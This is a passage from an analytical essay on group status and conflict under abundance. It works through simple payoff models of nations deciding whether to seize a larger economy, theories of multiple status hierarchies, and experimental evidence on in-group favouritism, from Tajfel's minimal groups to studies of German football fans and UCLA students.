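Bosworth and Snower (2019) modeled a related idea in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*. They assume that people mostly cooperate within their own group and compete for status with other groups, and that technology makes goods cheaper to produce but does little to reduce the time that friendship and care require. As productivity rises in the model, people spend more of their time on goods and status and less on one another, and their groups shrink. Growth still supplies useful goods, but once status goods make up a large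 enough share of production, further growth lowers welfare. Bosworth and Snower concluded from a rough calculation for the United Kingdom that this could happen in practice.

The model shows how growth could increase rivalry between groups even if nobody's tastes change. But it cannot show that groups want to outdo each other, because Bosworth and Snower assume it. They call their assumptions about how people treat insiders and outsiders "drastic simplifications".

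The claim can be tested on the earlier example of two nations choosing whether to share or seize a larger economy. Satisfaction in that example rises with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling a nation's wealth adds about 0.7. Suppose that ruling the other nation adds 10, and that a failed attempt still leaves the attacker with only its present wealth.

| Size of the new economy | Satisfaction added by taking half | Satisfaction added by taking everything and ruling | Seizure pays if the chance of failure is below | The same limit with no wish to rule |
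|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 0.4 | 11.1 | 96% | 63% |
| 1,000 times today's | 6.9 | 17.6 | 61% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 times today's | 13.8 | 24.5 | 44% | 5% |

In the thousandfold economy, an attack that fails with probability p is worth 17.6 × (1 − p) on average. This is more than the certain 6.9 from not attacking if p is below about 61 percent, so the nation would attack even if it were somewhat more likely to lose than to win. A nation that wanted only wealth would need to be more than 90 percent sure of winning.

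But growth still discourages the gamble, since the limit falls from 96 percent to 44 percent as the economy gets larger. The example shows that a wish for dominance makes nations more willing to fight, but not that abundance makes the problem worse. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is worth as much as the last, so a rich nation always has more growth to lose.

The stronger claim holds only if satisfaction from goods levels off. Suppose extra goods can never add more than 5 to a nation's satisfaction. A nation with no wish to rule gets about 5 from sharing and about 5 from seizing everything, so it has no reason to risk a fight. A nation that values ruling at 10 gets 5 from sharing and 15 from a successful seizure, so seizure is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is below 67 percent. That limit is the same whether the economy grows a thousandfold or a millionfold, so more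 growth cannot persuade the second nation to share.

The danger is greater once both nations have the new wealth. On the logarithmic scale, a failed attack that cost the attacker half its wealth would take away only 0.7, while success would add 10.7. Attacking would then be worth the risk at any chance of failure below 94 percent. If goods no longer mattered, the loss of wealth would not deter the attacker at all, and only the risk of losing lives or independence would.

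More goods also seem to have reduced the appetite for power in at least one historical case. Cass recalls Adam Smith's account of the great European landowners, who gave up their power over other people for "trinkets and baubles" when commerce gave them something to buy. Smith scorned the baubles, but they did less harm than private rule. Keynes expected that once accumulating wealth no longer mattered to society, people would stop applauding those who pursued it for its own sake, which would make wealth a poor route to honour. Rich people may want standing more than poor people do, but they will not necessarily seek it by ruling others.

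### How strong the wish would have to be

The 10 in the example is very large, equal on the logarithmic scale to the satisfaction from becoming about 22,000 times richer. If ruling the other nation were worth 1, the same as becoming 2.7 times richer, seizing the thousandfold economy would be worthwhile only with a chance of failure below 20 percent. The German respondents who chose higher standing over a larger income gave up a quarter of that income, which is worth about 0.3 on this scale. At that value, the chance of failure would have to be below 13 percent. Some respondents might have given up far more, and their choice concerned personal income rather than national power, so the survey cannot establish how much people value ruling another nation. But it suggests that far more people prefer being ahead than hold that preference strongly enough to justify a reckless war.

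The wish must also go unsatisfied in peacetime. Suppose that the honour a nation has in a peaceful world is worth 8 to it, compared with 10 for ruling, and that it would lose this honour if it attacked and failed. Sharing is then worth 14.9 and success still 17.6, so the limit drops from 61 percent to about 15 percent.

Many people who seem to want dominance may really want safety. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that people have a "restless desire of power after power" because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more. *De Cive* distinguishes people who hurt others because they think themselves superior from those who do so to defend themselves against such people. Even attackers may find it hard to tell which motive they have. In Horowitz's data on more than 150 deadly ethnic riots in over fifty countries, the killing often followed rumours that the victims had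 poisoned the water or raised an army. These rumours were almost always false. Rioters used them to justify the attack as self-defence, but approving bystanders also said that the victims had been arrogant.

If the value of 10 comes entirely from being safe from the other nation, and a reliable treaty would provide that safety as well as conquest would, then sharing is worth 16.9 and conquest 17.6. Seizure is then the better choice only if the chance of failure is below 4 percent. This threshold is lower than the 9 percent for a nation that cares only about wealth, because the attacker would also be risking its safety. However, the treaty has to protect both sides. If each nation feels safe only when the other is weak, safety is positional in Pagano's sense and the conflict remains.

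Other groups want respect. Hobbes wrote in a later chapter of *Leviathan* that people want their companions to value them as highly as they value themselves, and turn violent at signs of contempt. Scholars have often treated this desire as a desire for superiority, but the two are different. *The Natural Laws of Good Manners* (2018) points out that if everyone wanted superiority, being treated as an equal would feel like an insult and lead to war, yet Hobbes thought that people should acknowledge one another as equals for the sake of peace. A people that resents being despised may be content with equal standing, which every people can have at once.

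It is harder to give people the respect they want when they have a high opinion of themselves. If members of two nations each think their own is greater and want the other to agree, equal treatment will offend both. Horowitz notes that groups generally rate their own qualities above those of outsiders. For such groups the wish for respect has become positional, meaning they want to rank above the other group, and neither an apology nor equal status will satisfy it.

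Even a real wish to dominate other people depends on seeing them as a separate group. In the nineteenth-century United States, mobs attacked Catholics and Irish and German immigrants, and killed twenty-two Germans in Louisville in a single day in 1855. Horowitz attributes the end of these riots to Americans coming to regard the immigrants' descendants as part of their own group. This change did not require anyone to win or lose a contest for rank. Although two peoples can never both rule each other, in some worlds they may stop seeing themselves as separate.

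## The view that many groups can have high standing at once

Peoples that remain separate and proud may not need to fight over rank. Standing is comparative, as Hobbes and Hirsch thought, but people don't all have to compare themselves on the same scale. One nation can pride itself on its science and another on its music, and a nation that is losing on one scale can try to shift the comparison to another. All nations can also share some kinds of standing, such as recognition as an equal.

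### Many scales

People judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 jump shots out of 150. His neighbours each sink only one, so he thinks he is very good at basketball until Jerry West, a star professional, comes along.

In Nozick's model, people have scores on many dimensions, such as wealth, looks and intelligence, and differ in how much weight they give to each. Because they each rank everyone by their own weights, they can all place themselves near the top. This is harder when there are fewer dimensions. Nozick therefore doubted that equalizing wealth would reduce envy, because people would start comparing themselves on something else.

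The model also suggests that abundance alone would make nobody proud. Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of an Aristotle or a Goethe. Nozick replied that people at that level would take no more pride in it than they now take in being able to speak. Similarly, if AI gave every country superb hospitals, no country would feel distinguished by them.

Wilkinson (2006), in *Out of position*, used the idea to deny that rich societies must end up in zero-sum contests for status. Only one runner can win a race, but the number of races is not fixed, and new technology keeps adding more, as the bicycle did by making triathlons possible. Wilkinson was concerned with status as people experience it. The quarterback of a champion high-school team in a Texas town that loves football feels like a great man, and the greater fame of the professional quarterback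 Peyton Manning does not lessen that feeling. Friedman (2006), in *The Economics of Status*, remembered Harvard as a place where the student actors and the student politicians each believed that they were the most important people there.

*Parallel Status Hierarchies* describes villagers who rank even the lowest of their own people above every outsider. Every village can do this at once, so everyone can be near the top of the ranking they care about most. But these local rankings do not replace the wider one. Even people who socialize only with birdwatchers still think a senator or a film star is important.

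Nations may find it harder than individuals to ignore unwelcome comparisons. Wilkinson admitted that the quarterback would feel smaller if he were ever in a room with Manning, but he never is. A small country, however, can't move away from a large neighbour. Bertram (2006) pointed out in *Relativities* that Wilkinson was arguing that relative position hardly matters between individuals at the same time as the economist Tyler Cowen was insisting that Europe's position relative to the United States, China and India matters enormously. Both could be right, since people have far more choice of company than countries do.

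### Three nations and three scales

Suppose three invented nations have these scores out of ten.

| | Science | Music | Wealth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Bera | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Cora | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |

If Ardans care only about science, Berans only about music and Corans only about wealth, each nation ranks itself first. This can also happen when each gives half the weight to its favourite scale and a quarter to each of the other two.

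| Who is judging | Arda's score | Bera's score | Cora's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardans | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Berans | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Corans | 6.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

Each people still ranks itself first. Ardans do so as long as they give science more than 40 percent of the weight and split the rest evenly. Berans need to give music more than about 43 percent. Below those levels, both peoples would rank Cora first.

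If all three peoples come to care only about wealth, Cora ranks first and Bera last, and Bera's music no longer raises its standing. If they all accept the plain average as the true ranking, Cora is first again. Either way, there is now only one first place, so Ardans who want it have a reason to want Cora to do worse.

In *Class, Flatus, Parties*, Farrell (2006) thought something like this overall ranking already exists. A world-class Scrabble player gets little respect from people who don't play Scrabble, while strangers invite a world-class footballer to parties, and both players are aware of the difference. Wilkinson replied that nobody can say whether Peyton Manning ranks above the chief justice of the United States. He also quoted Julian Sanchez's memory of a high school where the athletes, the hippies, the skaters and the computer nerds each thought their own clique was the coolest.

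In the comments under his post, Farrell conceded that people disagree about which scales matter more, but held that the scales are still connected, so adding more of them cannot make everyone happy. This concession weakens his argument considerably. In the example, the three peoples care about all three scales, but each still ranks itself first because they disagree moderately about the weights.

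But being first in their own eyes may not be enough for them. Ardans and Corans both rank Bera last. Berans can still be proud of their country, but those who want the others to admit that Bera is the greatest will not be satisfied.

A nation may also not lead on any scale. If each of the three nations is equally likely to lead on any given scale, the chance that every nation leads on at least one is 22 percent with three scales and 95 percent with ten. *Hierarchies of Status* similarly calculates that 75 percent of individuals are above average on at least one of two scales, and 87.5 percent on at least one of three. Both calculations assume that doing well on one scale is unrelated to doing well on another. That is unlikely for nations, because a rich nation can pay for both laboratories and orchestras.

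### Where new scales come from

New scales of status may appear without anybody planning them. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), Vlad Tarko starts from Hirsch's worry that contests for status could overrun rich societies. The paper classifies positional goods to explain why competition for some does more harm than competition for others. It then uses a model of rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture a prize instead of producing something, to examine how the supply of these goods responds to price changes.

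Tarko predicts that markets will tend to break up the worst kinds of positional good into competing hierarchies, and make some kinds disappear. They will also tend to turn the most damaging status contests into contests for prestige, which do more good. According to *Some status games are worth playing*, which summarizes work by Congleton, outsiders gain little when two climbers compete to reach the highest peaks, but they gain knowledge when scientists compete for prestige. By the same reasoning, nations that competed to cure diseases would help one another.

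Tarko also argues that governments often prop up a single dominant hierarchy. This makes the model less reassuring about nations, because governments are the main participants in contests between them. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* notes that scales of status easily become entrenched and may survive after they have stopped meaning much. A nation could go on measuring itself by the size of its army or territory long after either stopped making it safer.

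More first places may also mean that each is worth less. PopMatters' *Against the case against zero-sum positionality* argues against Wilkinson that society decides which contests count, so a person who picks an obscure one ends up as "king of an insignificant hill". Friedman agreed that status depends on what others think, but added that people have some choice about whose opinions matter to them.

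Suppose first place is worth 9 on a scale that all three nations care about and 3 on a scale that only the winner's own people care about. Lower places are worth nothing. A nation with a one-in-three chance of winning the shared contest has an expected payoff of 3, the same as it would get for certain by leading on its own scale. Separate scales then divide the same total standing more evenly. Nations that dislike risk should still prefer separate scales, but Cora, which expects to win a contest over wealth or the overall average, would rather keep the shared contest.

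Nations can therefore compete over which scale to use, because each gains if the others adopt the scale on which it does best. Wohlforth argues that states are more likely to fight when their rankings are unclear. This is also a concern here, because several competing scales make the overall ranking less clear to anyone who still cares about it.

An organized campaign for more scales of standing could also defeat itself. Nozick thought the best hope of avoiding widespread differences in self-esteem was for people to have no common list of what matters. But he warned that the more central and popular an effort to bring this about became, the more people would judge themselves by their contribution to it. Nations could end up competing to be the most generous in honouring others, though this would be one of the better forms of competition.

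### Changing the scale

A group that is losing on one scale can try to persuade others to judge it on another, which social psychologists call "social creativity". Larson and Shevchenko (2003), in *Shortcut to Greatness*, use the idea to explain Soviet foreign policy between 1985 and 1991, when the Soviet Union stopped treating conflict between capitalism and socialism as inevitable and began to favour cooperation on global problems.

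The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called this "new thinking". In *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, Cherniaev traces the phrase to a private talk with Margaret Thatcher in December 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. It then meant little more than constructive dialogue and a search for areas of agreement, but it soon came to mean much more. According to Snyder (1988), Gorbachev made substantial concessions to reach the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact rearrange their conventional forces purely for defence. *The Gorbachev Prospect* (1989) describes actual cuts in Soviet weapons and forces, a willingness to settle regional conflicts, and talk of a "common European house".

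Larson and Shevchenko argue that neither material pressures nor new ideas explain why Gorbachev chose such radical reforms over more conventional ones. In their account, his "new thinking" let the Soviet Union raise its standing by promoting the principles of a new world order, even as it pulled back and accommodated the West.

Cutting forces saves money, so a government might do it without caring about standing. But *The Gorbachev Prospect* also reports that the Soviet Union used scarce dollars to pay UN dues it had long withheld. That fits this account better because a wish to save money cannot explain it, although a sincere belief in cooperation could.

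The case is a limited guide to what other powers would do. The Soviet Union was retreating, which gave it a reason to look for another kind of greatness. A country winning on the old scale would not have that reason. The Soviet Union also broke up in 1991, so nobody can tell how long such standing would have satisfied its people.

### Standing that everyone can hold

A nation can also have standing as a recognized member of a community of equals, without coming first at anything. Cass's example was equal citizenship. IPPR's *What should social democrats believe?* outlines a similar view from the political theorist Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that equality means people relating to one another with equal power, esteem and standing.

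States already have equal standing in the United Nations General Assembly. Each member has one vote, however small it is, and admitting a new member does not lower the standing of the others. But the United Nations also ranks its members, since only five have permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council.

Nozick doubted that people get much self-esteem from what everybody has. Few citizens feel proud of having the vote, though Nozick allowed that people may have felt prouder of it when fewer had it. Students admitted to a famous college feel most distinguished in their last two months of high school, before they are surrounded by others who got in. Likewise, a newly independent people may celebrate its seat at the United Nations, while older members hardly think about theirs.

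Equal recognition is therefore better at preventing humiliation than at giving people pride. A group that wants distinction will also need something else, such as a measure on which it ranks above others.

Nozick considered an exception to the comparative theory. It makes sense to want to be as wise or holy as possible, but it would be bizarre to want to be holier than everyone else. A nation that cared most about such things could be proud without comparing itself to others. Nozick expected the exception to matter a great deal to some individuals but very little to society at large.

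### Whether people honour help or harm

Separate scales would do little for peace if people gave the most honour to whoever could hurt them most, because every nation would then want others to fear it. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) tested what people honour in individuals. In their data, 2,751 people in 14 countries, most of them college students, judged how each of 240 traits, acts and events would affect a man's or a woman's status among their peers. The items included being physically strong and doing work for charity. Separate groups of Americans, 425 people in all, judged how far each item suggested that a person was able or willing to benefit others, or to harm them.

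Across the 14 countries, people who showed signs of being able and willing to benefit others tended to have higher status. Once the analysis took these signs into account, the ability to do harm slightly raised men's status but had no clear effect on women's. Willingness to do harm had no clear effect for either.

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, objected that the four ratings overlap so much that analysing them together hides the effect of harm. When they compared only the two ratings of ability, the effects of benefits and harm were 0.74 and 0.26 for men, and 0.78 and 0.14 for women. In an extended reply, *Status foundations*, Durkee and colleagues dealt with the overlap in other ways and again found that benefits mattered more. Cheng and colleagues agree that benefits matter more in these data, but they hold that harm also reliably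 adds to status, and they cite other studies in which dominance and prestige had similarly large effects.

The study does not show that nations earn standing in the same way. The raters judged individuals among their peers, and they predicted how status works instead of granting it. Durkee and colleagues suggest that pure domination may be a better route to status when a coalition uses it against outsiders, because it then benefits the coalition's own members. A general who seizes a neighbouring country's farmland harms the people there but may benefit people at home. Honouring people for the good they do could therefore reward aggression abroad.

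*Be careful what you wish for* reports five preregistered studies in which people gave less status to those who seemed to want it badly, mainly because they saw them as selfish. If nations reacted to each other like this, openly striving for first place would make it harder to win. But these studies also concerned only individuals.

### Admiration without obedience

None of the three mechanisms gives a nation power over others. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) defines prestige as deference that people give freely, usually to those who can benefit them, and dominance as deference based on fear. *Status—is it what we think it is?* makes a related distinction between respect, which many members of a group can have at once, and control of the group, which they cannot.

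Prestige does bring some influence. If the whole world admires Bera's music, young Ardans may learn the Beran language and copy Beran clothes. But they can stop whenever they like. People who wish to dominate want obedience that others are not free to withdraw. More prizes and praise would not satisfy them, any more than they would satisfy Fukuyama's conquering tyrant.

One such nation can also spoil the arrangement for the rest. A reader who commented on Farrell's post hoped that nations might come to see their ways of life as too different to rank, an idea taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, but asked how long it would be before some group rejected this and tried to restore a hierarchy with itself on top. If that group used force, its neighbours would have to compete on military strength, even if they would rather be known for something else.

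## Experiments on wanting one's group to do well or to do better than others

How often groups would break the peace depends partly on how many of their members want to stand above other groups and how many only want their own group to do well. The two wishes are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because most successes satisfy both. A new car industry, for example, makes a country richer and also moves it ahead of its neighbours. Since about 1970, psychologists have tried to separate the wishes by asking people to choose between more for their own group and a larger lead over another group.

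### Groups that mean almost nothing

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues assigned schoolboys to groups that the boys had almost no reason to care about. In one experiment, outlined in Psychology Rocks' *Tajfel et al (1970): Minimal Groups Experiment*, 64 British boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy that he was an overestimator or an underestimator. Another experiment used 48 boys from a state school in Bristol, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*. The experimenters told each of these boys that he preferred the paintings of Klee or those of Kandinsky. They actually assigned the labels at random. Each boy then divided money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He never gave money to himself, and he did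 not know which group his friends were in.

The boys chose by picking a column from a printed grid, or matrix. *Prejudice*, by the social psychologist Rupert Brown (2011), reproduces two of these. In the simpler one, every column divides 23 points between a Klee boy and a Kandinsky boy, ranging from 18–5 to 5–18. More than 70 percent of the boys favoured their own group, and the average choice lay between 14–9 and 13–10 in their own group's favour. But choices on this matrix can't show whether the boys wanted their group to do well or to do better than the other, because every extra point for a boy's own group also widens its lead.

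The other matrix separates the two motives. The table below shows it for a boy in the Kandinsky group, with a row added for his group's lead over the other group.

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kandinsky boy gets** | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **Klee boy gets** | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
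| **Kandinsky lead** | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first column gives his own group the most points, but it gives the Klee boy 6 more than that. In the last column, his group has its largest lead but gets 12 points fewer than in the first. Each step to the right takes 1 point from his own group and 2 from the other. Under the formula for the comparison coefficient, r, a boy would choose the first column if his r was below 0.5 and the last if it was above.

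The average choice in the Kandinsky group fell between 13–13 and 12–11, so the boys gave up an average of between 6 and 7 points that their own group could have had. Brown interprets this as a wish to maximize the difference between the groups, but an equal split alone gives up 6 of those points. An average halfway between the two columns could mean that half the boys chose 13–13 and half chose 12–11, which would suggest that many boys had a mild wish to be ahead. It could also mean that eleven boys in twelve chose 13–13 and one in twelve went all the way to 7–1, which would suggest that very few had a strong wish to be ahead.

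Tajfel and colleagues compared the boys' choices across several kinds of matrix. They concluded that trying to get the largest difference in favor of their own group had the clearest effect on those choices, even when it meant sacrificing other advantages. Wanting the most for their own group also had an effect, but the total paid to both groups had no significant effect. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, drew the same conclusion from later experiments and added that fairness also influenced choices. They also reported that people were less generous when dividing money between two members of the other group than between two members of their own, even though generosity would have cost their own group nothing.

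Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory from these results. They argued that people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and judge a group's worth by comparing it with relevant others. If so, people who care about their group will tend to want it to be superior at something, even when the groups' interests don't conflict. Love of one's group would then be hard to separate from the wish for it to rank above others.

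### What the minimal groups leave open

The basic bias is easy to reproduce. Brown counts more than 20 replications in several countries. It appeared even when experimenters told people that they had assigned the groups at random, so a shared taste in painting cannot explain it. Critics complained that Tajfel's matrices did not measure the various motives independently. Researchers then designed new matrices and found the bias again (Otten, 2016, *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*).

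Otten is more cautious about the motive and says only that the wish for a lead was sometimes stronger than the wish for profit. In an earlier Dutch experiment, Rabbie and Horwitz (1969) divided schoolchildren into greens and blues. At first, they found that the children rated their own colour more favourably only when a coin toss had given one group transistor radios and the other nothing. A bias from the labels alone appeared when the researchers later enlarged that part of the sample, so this experiment too suggests that a label alone has little effect.

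The boys may have discriminated because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always conform to it. Each boy may also have favoured members of his own group in return for the favour he expected from them. That would explain why boys gave more to their own group, but not why they would accept fewer points for it to put it ahead of the other group.

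Members of arbitrary groups favor their own group mostly when they hand out good things. Otten reports that group membership has no reliable effect when they assign punishments or negative traits. The bias was also stronger among American participants than among Japanese ones.

Artificial groups are also easier to dissolve than real ones. In one experiment that Brown describes, boys and girls each thought their own sex had done better at some games. When the experimenters gave out red and blue pens so that each colour group included both boys and girls, this bias disappeared. But a shared nationality or language did not remove bias between Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh. People rated those of their own religion favourably and others much less so, whatever else they had in common.

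### Giving up money for a lead

In an Eastern European fable, God offers a poor peasant called Vladimir anything he wants, but his neighbour Ivan will get double. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) looked for similar choices among 186 White undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles.

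At the end of a 13-page questionnaire, they asked the students to imagine that the university's regents were about to fund student organizations, some mostly White and others mostly minority. The 176 students who answered each chose one of seven ways to divide the money.

| To White organizations ($ million) | To minority organizations ($ million) | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 11.4% |
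| 17 | 21 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 4.5% |

About 16 percent of the students made Vladimir's choice to some degree, accepting less than $13 million for their own group so that it would get more than the other. Another 28 percent gave White organizations more than $13 million and minority organizations even more. Some of these students may have wanted as much as possible for their own group, while others may have wanted to favour minorities.

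Each step down the table costs one's own group half as much as it costs the other, the same exchange rate as in Tajfel's matrix. The formula for r again predicts that everyone will choose one end or the other, but 84 percent of the students chose neither. They might have chosen something in the middle if extra money mattered less and less to them, but that would not explain why so many chose exact equality. Most seem to have valued an equal split for its own sake.

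A positional wish could still explain that choice. A student who hated seeing the group fall behind, but got nothing from being ahead, would also choose 13–13. Such a student would object to a neighbour's good fortune, while someone who simply valued fairness might not, but the experiment's results cannot show which motive a student had.

Sidanius and colleagues also examined which students preferred a lead for their own group. They measured social dominance orientation with a 16-item questionnaire on how far people think some groups should rank above others. One item was "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". They also measured how strongly students identified with their ethnic group, and whether students thought better jobs for African Americans meant fewer good jobs for Whites.

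The preference for a lead correlated at 0.31 with dominance orientation and at 0.23 with the belief that the groups were in competition (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Its correlation with ethnic identification was only 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance, and disappeared when the analysis controlled for the other measures. This is evidence against the view that people who are more attached to their group have a stronger wish to see it ahead of others.

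However, this is one study of one campus, and no money depended on the answers. White students may have been reluctant to favour White organizations openly, particularly after several pages of questions about race, so the true share willing to pay for a lead could be higher than 16 percent.

### Helping one's group without harming the other

In Tajfel's matrix, people must accept less money for their own group to put it ahead of the other, while a later game offers a lead at no extra cost. In *"In-group love" and "out-group hate"* (2008), Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv started from an older game between two groups of three. Each player could keep some money or spend it in a way that helped their own group and harmed the other. A player who spent it might have wanted to help, to harm or both, so the new game added an option that helped the player's own group equally and didn't affect the other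 group.

The payments below come from a later version in Weisel and Böhm's *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015).

| Choice | The player gets | Each of two teammates gets | Each of three opponents gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | €40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help own group only | €20 | €20 | 0 |
| Help own group and harm the other | €20 | €20 | −€20 |

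Helping costs the player €20 and gives the two teammates €40 between them. Harming the opponents as well costs nothing more, so anyone with even a slight wish to be ahead of the other group, or to hurt it, should prefer helping and harming to helping alone. Weisel and Böhm report that in the 2008 results, contributions to the harmful option were about 30 percent when it was the only way to help, but about 6 percent when players could help without harming. Letting teammates talk beforehand made them more generous to each other but no more aggressive towards the other group.

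This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Tajfel's experiments. If people will sacrifice their own group's money to get ahead of another group, they should be eager to get ahead when they don't have to sacrifice any. Later experiments, in which the players first went through several rounds of conflict, gave similar results. But all these groups were artificial, and nobody had a reason to dislike the opponents before the game began. Also, Tajfel's boys created a lead by giving less to the other group, while players in this game had to take money away from it.

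### Football fans and party supporters

Weisel and Böhm tested both explanations with 395 German football fans who supported Borussia Dortmund, Schalke, Köln or Leverkusen. Each fan faced fans of their own club, of an ordinary competitor, or of their club's traditional enemy. Some played the older game and some played the version with a harmless way to help. Others played a new version in which they could help their own group alone or help both groups equally, at the same cost to themselves. In that version, fans who helped only their own group withheld a benefit they could have given the opponents at no extra cost.

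When fans could help their own side only by harming the other, 58 percent did so. In the two versions that gave them a choice, 83 percent helped their own side. Some fans, it seems, would rather keep their money than help their side at the other's expense.

In the version with a harmless option, 56 percent helped their own group without harming the other, and 23 percent chose to harm it, a far larger share than in the artificial groups. In the version about withholding, 53 percent helped both groups and 35 percent helped only their own. When the other group was a traditional enemy, 60 percent withheld the free benefit.

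A second study replaced the clubs with political parties. Its participants were 1,550 students at three German universities who each supported one of four mainstream parties. Some faced supporters of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that the students saw as morally opposed to their own. Weisel and Böhm's regression estimates imply that the following percentages of players gave up their money to help their group.

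| Opponents | Fans who harmed | Fans who withheld help | Students who harmed | Students who withheld help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own club or party | 33 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Weak rival | 22 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Strong rival | 33 | 67 | 17 | 33 |
| NPD | – | – | 49 | 85 |

A third of contributing fans harmed people who supported their own club, which hatred between clubs cannot explain. Some may have misread the game, and others may have wanted to beat whoever was on the other side. The share was no higher when the other side supported a traditional enemy, so enmity does not seem to have made fans more willing to harm.

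However, enmity made people much less willing to help. Fans who contributed were about five times as likely to withhold a free benefit from a traditional enemy as from other fans of their own club. The pattern was weaker among the students, perhaps because the mainstream German parties often govern together, or because Weisel and Böhm recruited the fans through their clubs' own web pages.

The NPD case is different, since about half of the contributing students were willing to take money from its supporters. These students may not have cared about their own party's rank. They could have thought that people with such views deserved to lose money, or that the money might help a cause they considered dangerous. Moral disapproval, spite and a wish to see their own party ahead all lead to the same choice here, so the game cannot distinguish between them.

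The stakes were also small. Weisel and Böhm paid only six randomly chosen participants in the football study according to their decisions. A fan's €40 was therefore worth about 61 cents on average, so acting on loyalty or malice cost little. Even so, the pattern explains much of the difference between Tajfel's results and those of the later game. People readily widen a lead by withholding good things from a rival, but most are reluctant to do it by causing harm.

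That reluctance may offer less protection under abundance than it seems to. If a rich nation could cure a rival's diseases at almost no cost, its citizens could keep a large gap between the two nations by doing nothing.

### National pride and foreign losses

Unlike games played for a few euros, surveys can measure how people feel about their country. In *Toward a Measure of Patriotic and Nationalistic Attitudes*, Kosterman and Feshbach (1989) gave a long questionnaire to Americans, most of them students, and looked for groups of statements that the same people tended to agree with. Statements of love for the country and pride in it formed one group, which they called patriotism. Claims that America was superior and ought to have the most say in the world formed another, which they called nationalism. The two were related, but a person could score high on patriotism and low on nationalism.

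This fits the idea that people can have partial wishes without positional ones. However, the nationalism scale combines a wish for one's country to be the best with a wish for it to have authority over others, so it cannot show how many people would be satisfied with admiration alone.

Attachment to a country may also take a different form depending on what people compare it with. In four studies from Germany and Britain, reported in *Nationalism and Patriotism* (2001), Mummendey, Klink and Brown prompted some people to compare their country with other countries and others to compare it with its own past. Among people who made the comparison with other countries, those who felt more positively about their own also tended to reject foreigners more, but this connection did not appear among people who made the comparison with the past.

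People can therefore feel proud that their country is improving without needing another country to do worse. But a short prompt in a questionnaire has a weak influence, and rival politicians and newspapers compare the country with others every day.

*The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) reports a survey experiment with a sample of the American population that varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt Americans and people in the partner country. Americans generally showed partiality, giving more weight to gains for Americans than to gains for foreigners. But some of those who saw trade as a competition between countries preferred a policy that helped America and hurt its partner to one that helped both. Their choice was similar to that of the football fans, except that the policy they preferred actively harmed the other group.

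Answers of this kind may partly rest on mistakes. Someone who believes that a foreigner's gain must be an American's loss will oppose that gain even if they only want Americans to do well, not to do better than others. *If You Rise, I Fall* (Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo, 2022) found a similar mistake in nine studies of policies that reduce inequality between groups. Members of the better-off group tended to think that such policies would harm their access to resources, even when the policies took nothing away from them. In experiments with invented groups, some even voted for inequality that cost them money.

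The psychologist Derek Brown followed this up in five studies with 4,191 people, reported in *Examining the Causes and Consequences of the Misperception* (2023). Members of advantaged groups again thought that policies would harm their group when those policies did not affect its resources, while members of disadvantaged groups judged the same policies accurately. But when a policy took resources from the advantaged group and gave the disadvantaged group nothing, members of both groups wrongly thought that the disadvantaged group would benefit.

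People seem to confuse a smaller lead with a loss. Some who appear to want their group to do better than others may therefore only want it to do well, and falsely believe that equality would hurt it. Correcting that belief might remove the conflict. But people who dislike losing their lead may also persuade themselves that equality will hurt them, because they have a reason to believe it. A survey can then record the belief without revealing the wish behind it.

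### Parents and their children's rank

Most of these studies concern strangers who share a label. Family loyalty is much stronger, and the German survey by Behringer and colleagues suggests that it includes wanting one's child to do better than others. Respondents chose between a world in which their child had an IQ of 100 and other children averaged 90, and one in which their child had an IQ of 110 and others averaged 120. IQ was the only item on which more people chose the higher relative standing than the higher absolute level. A fairly large share also preferred their child to have school grades that were worse in absolute terms but better than those of classmates.

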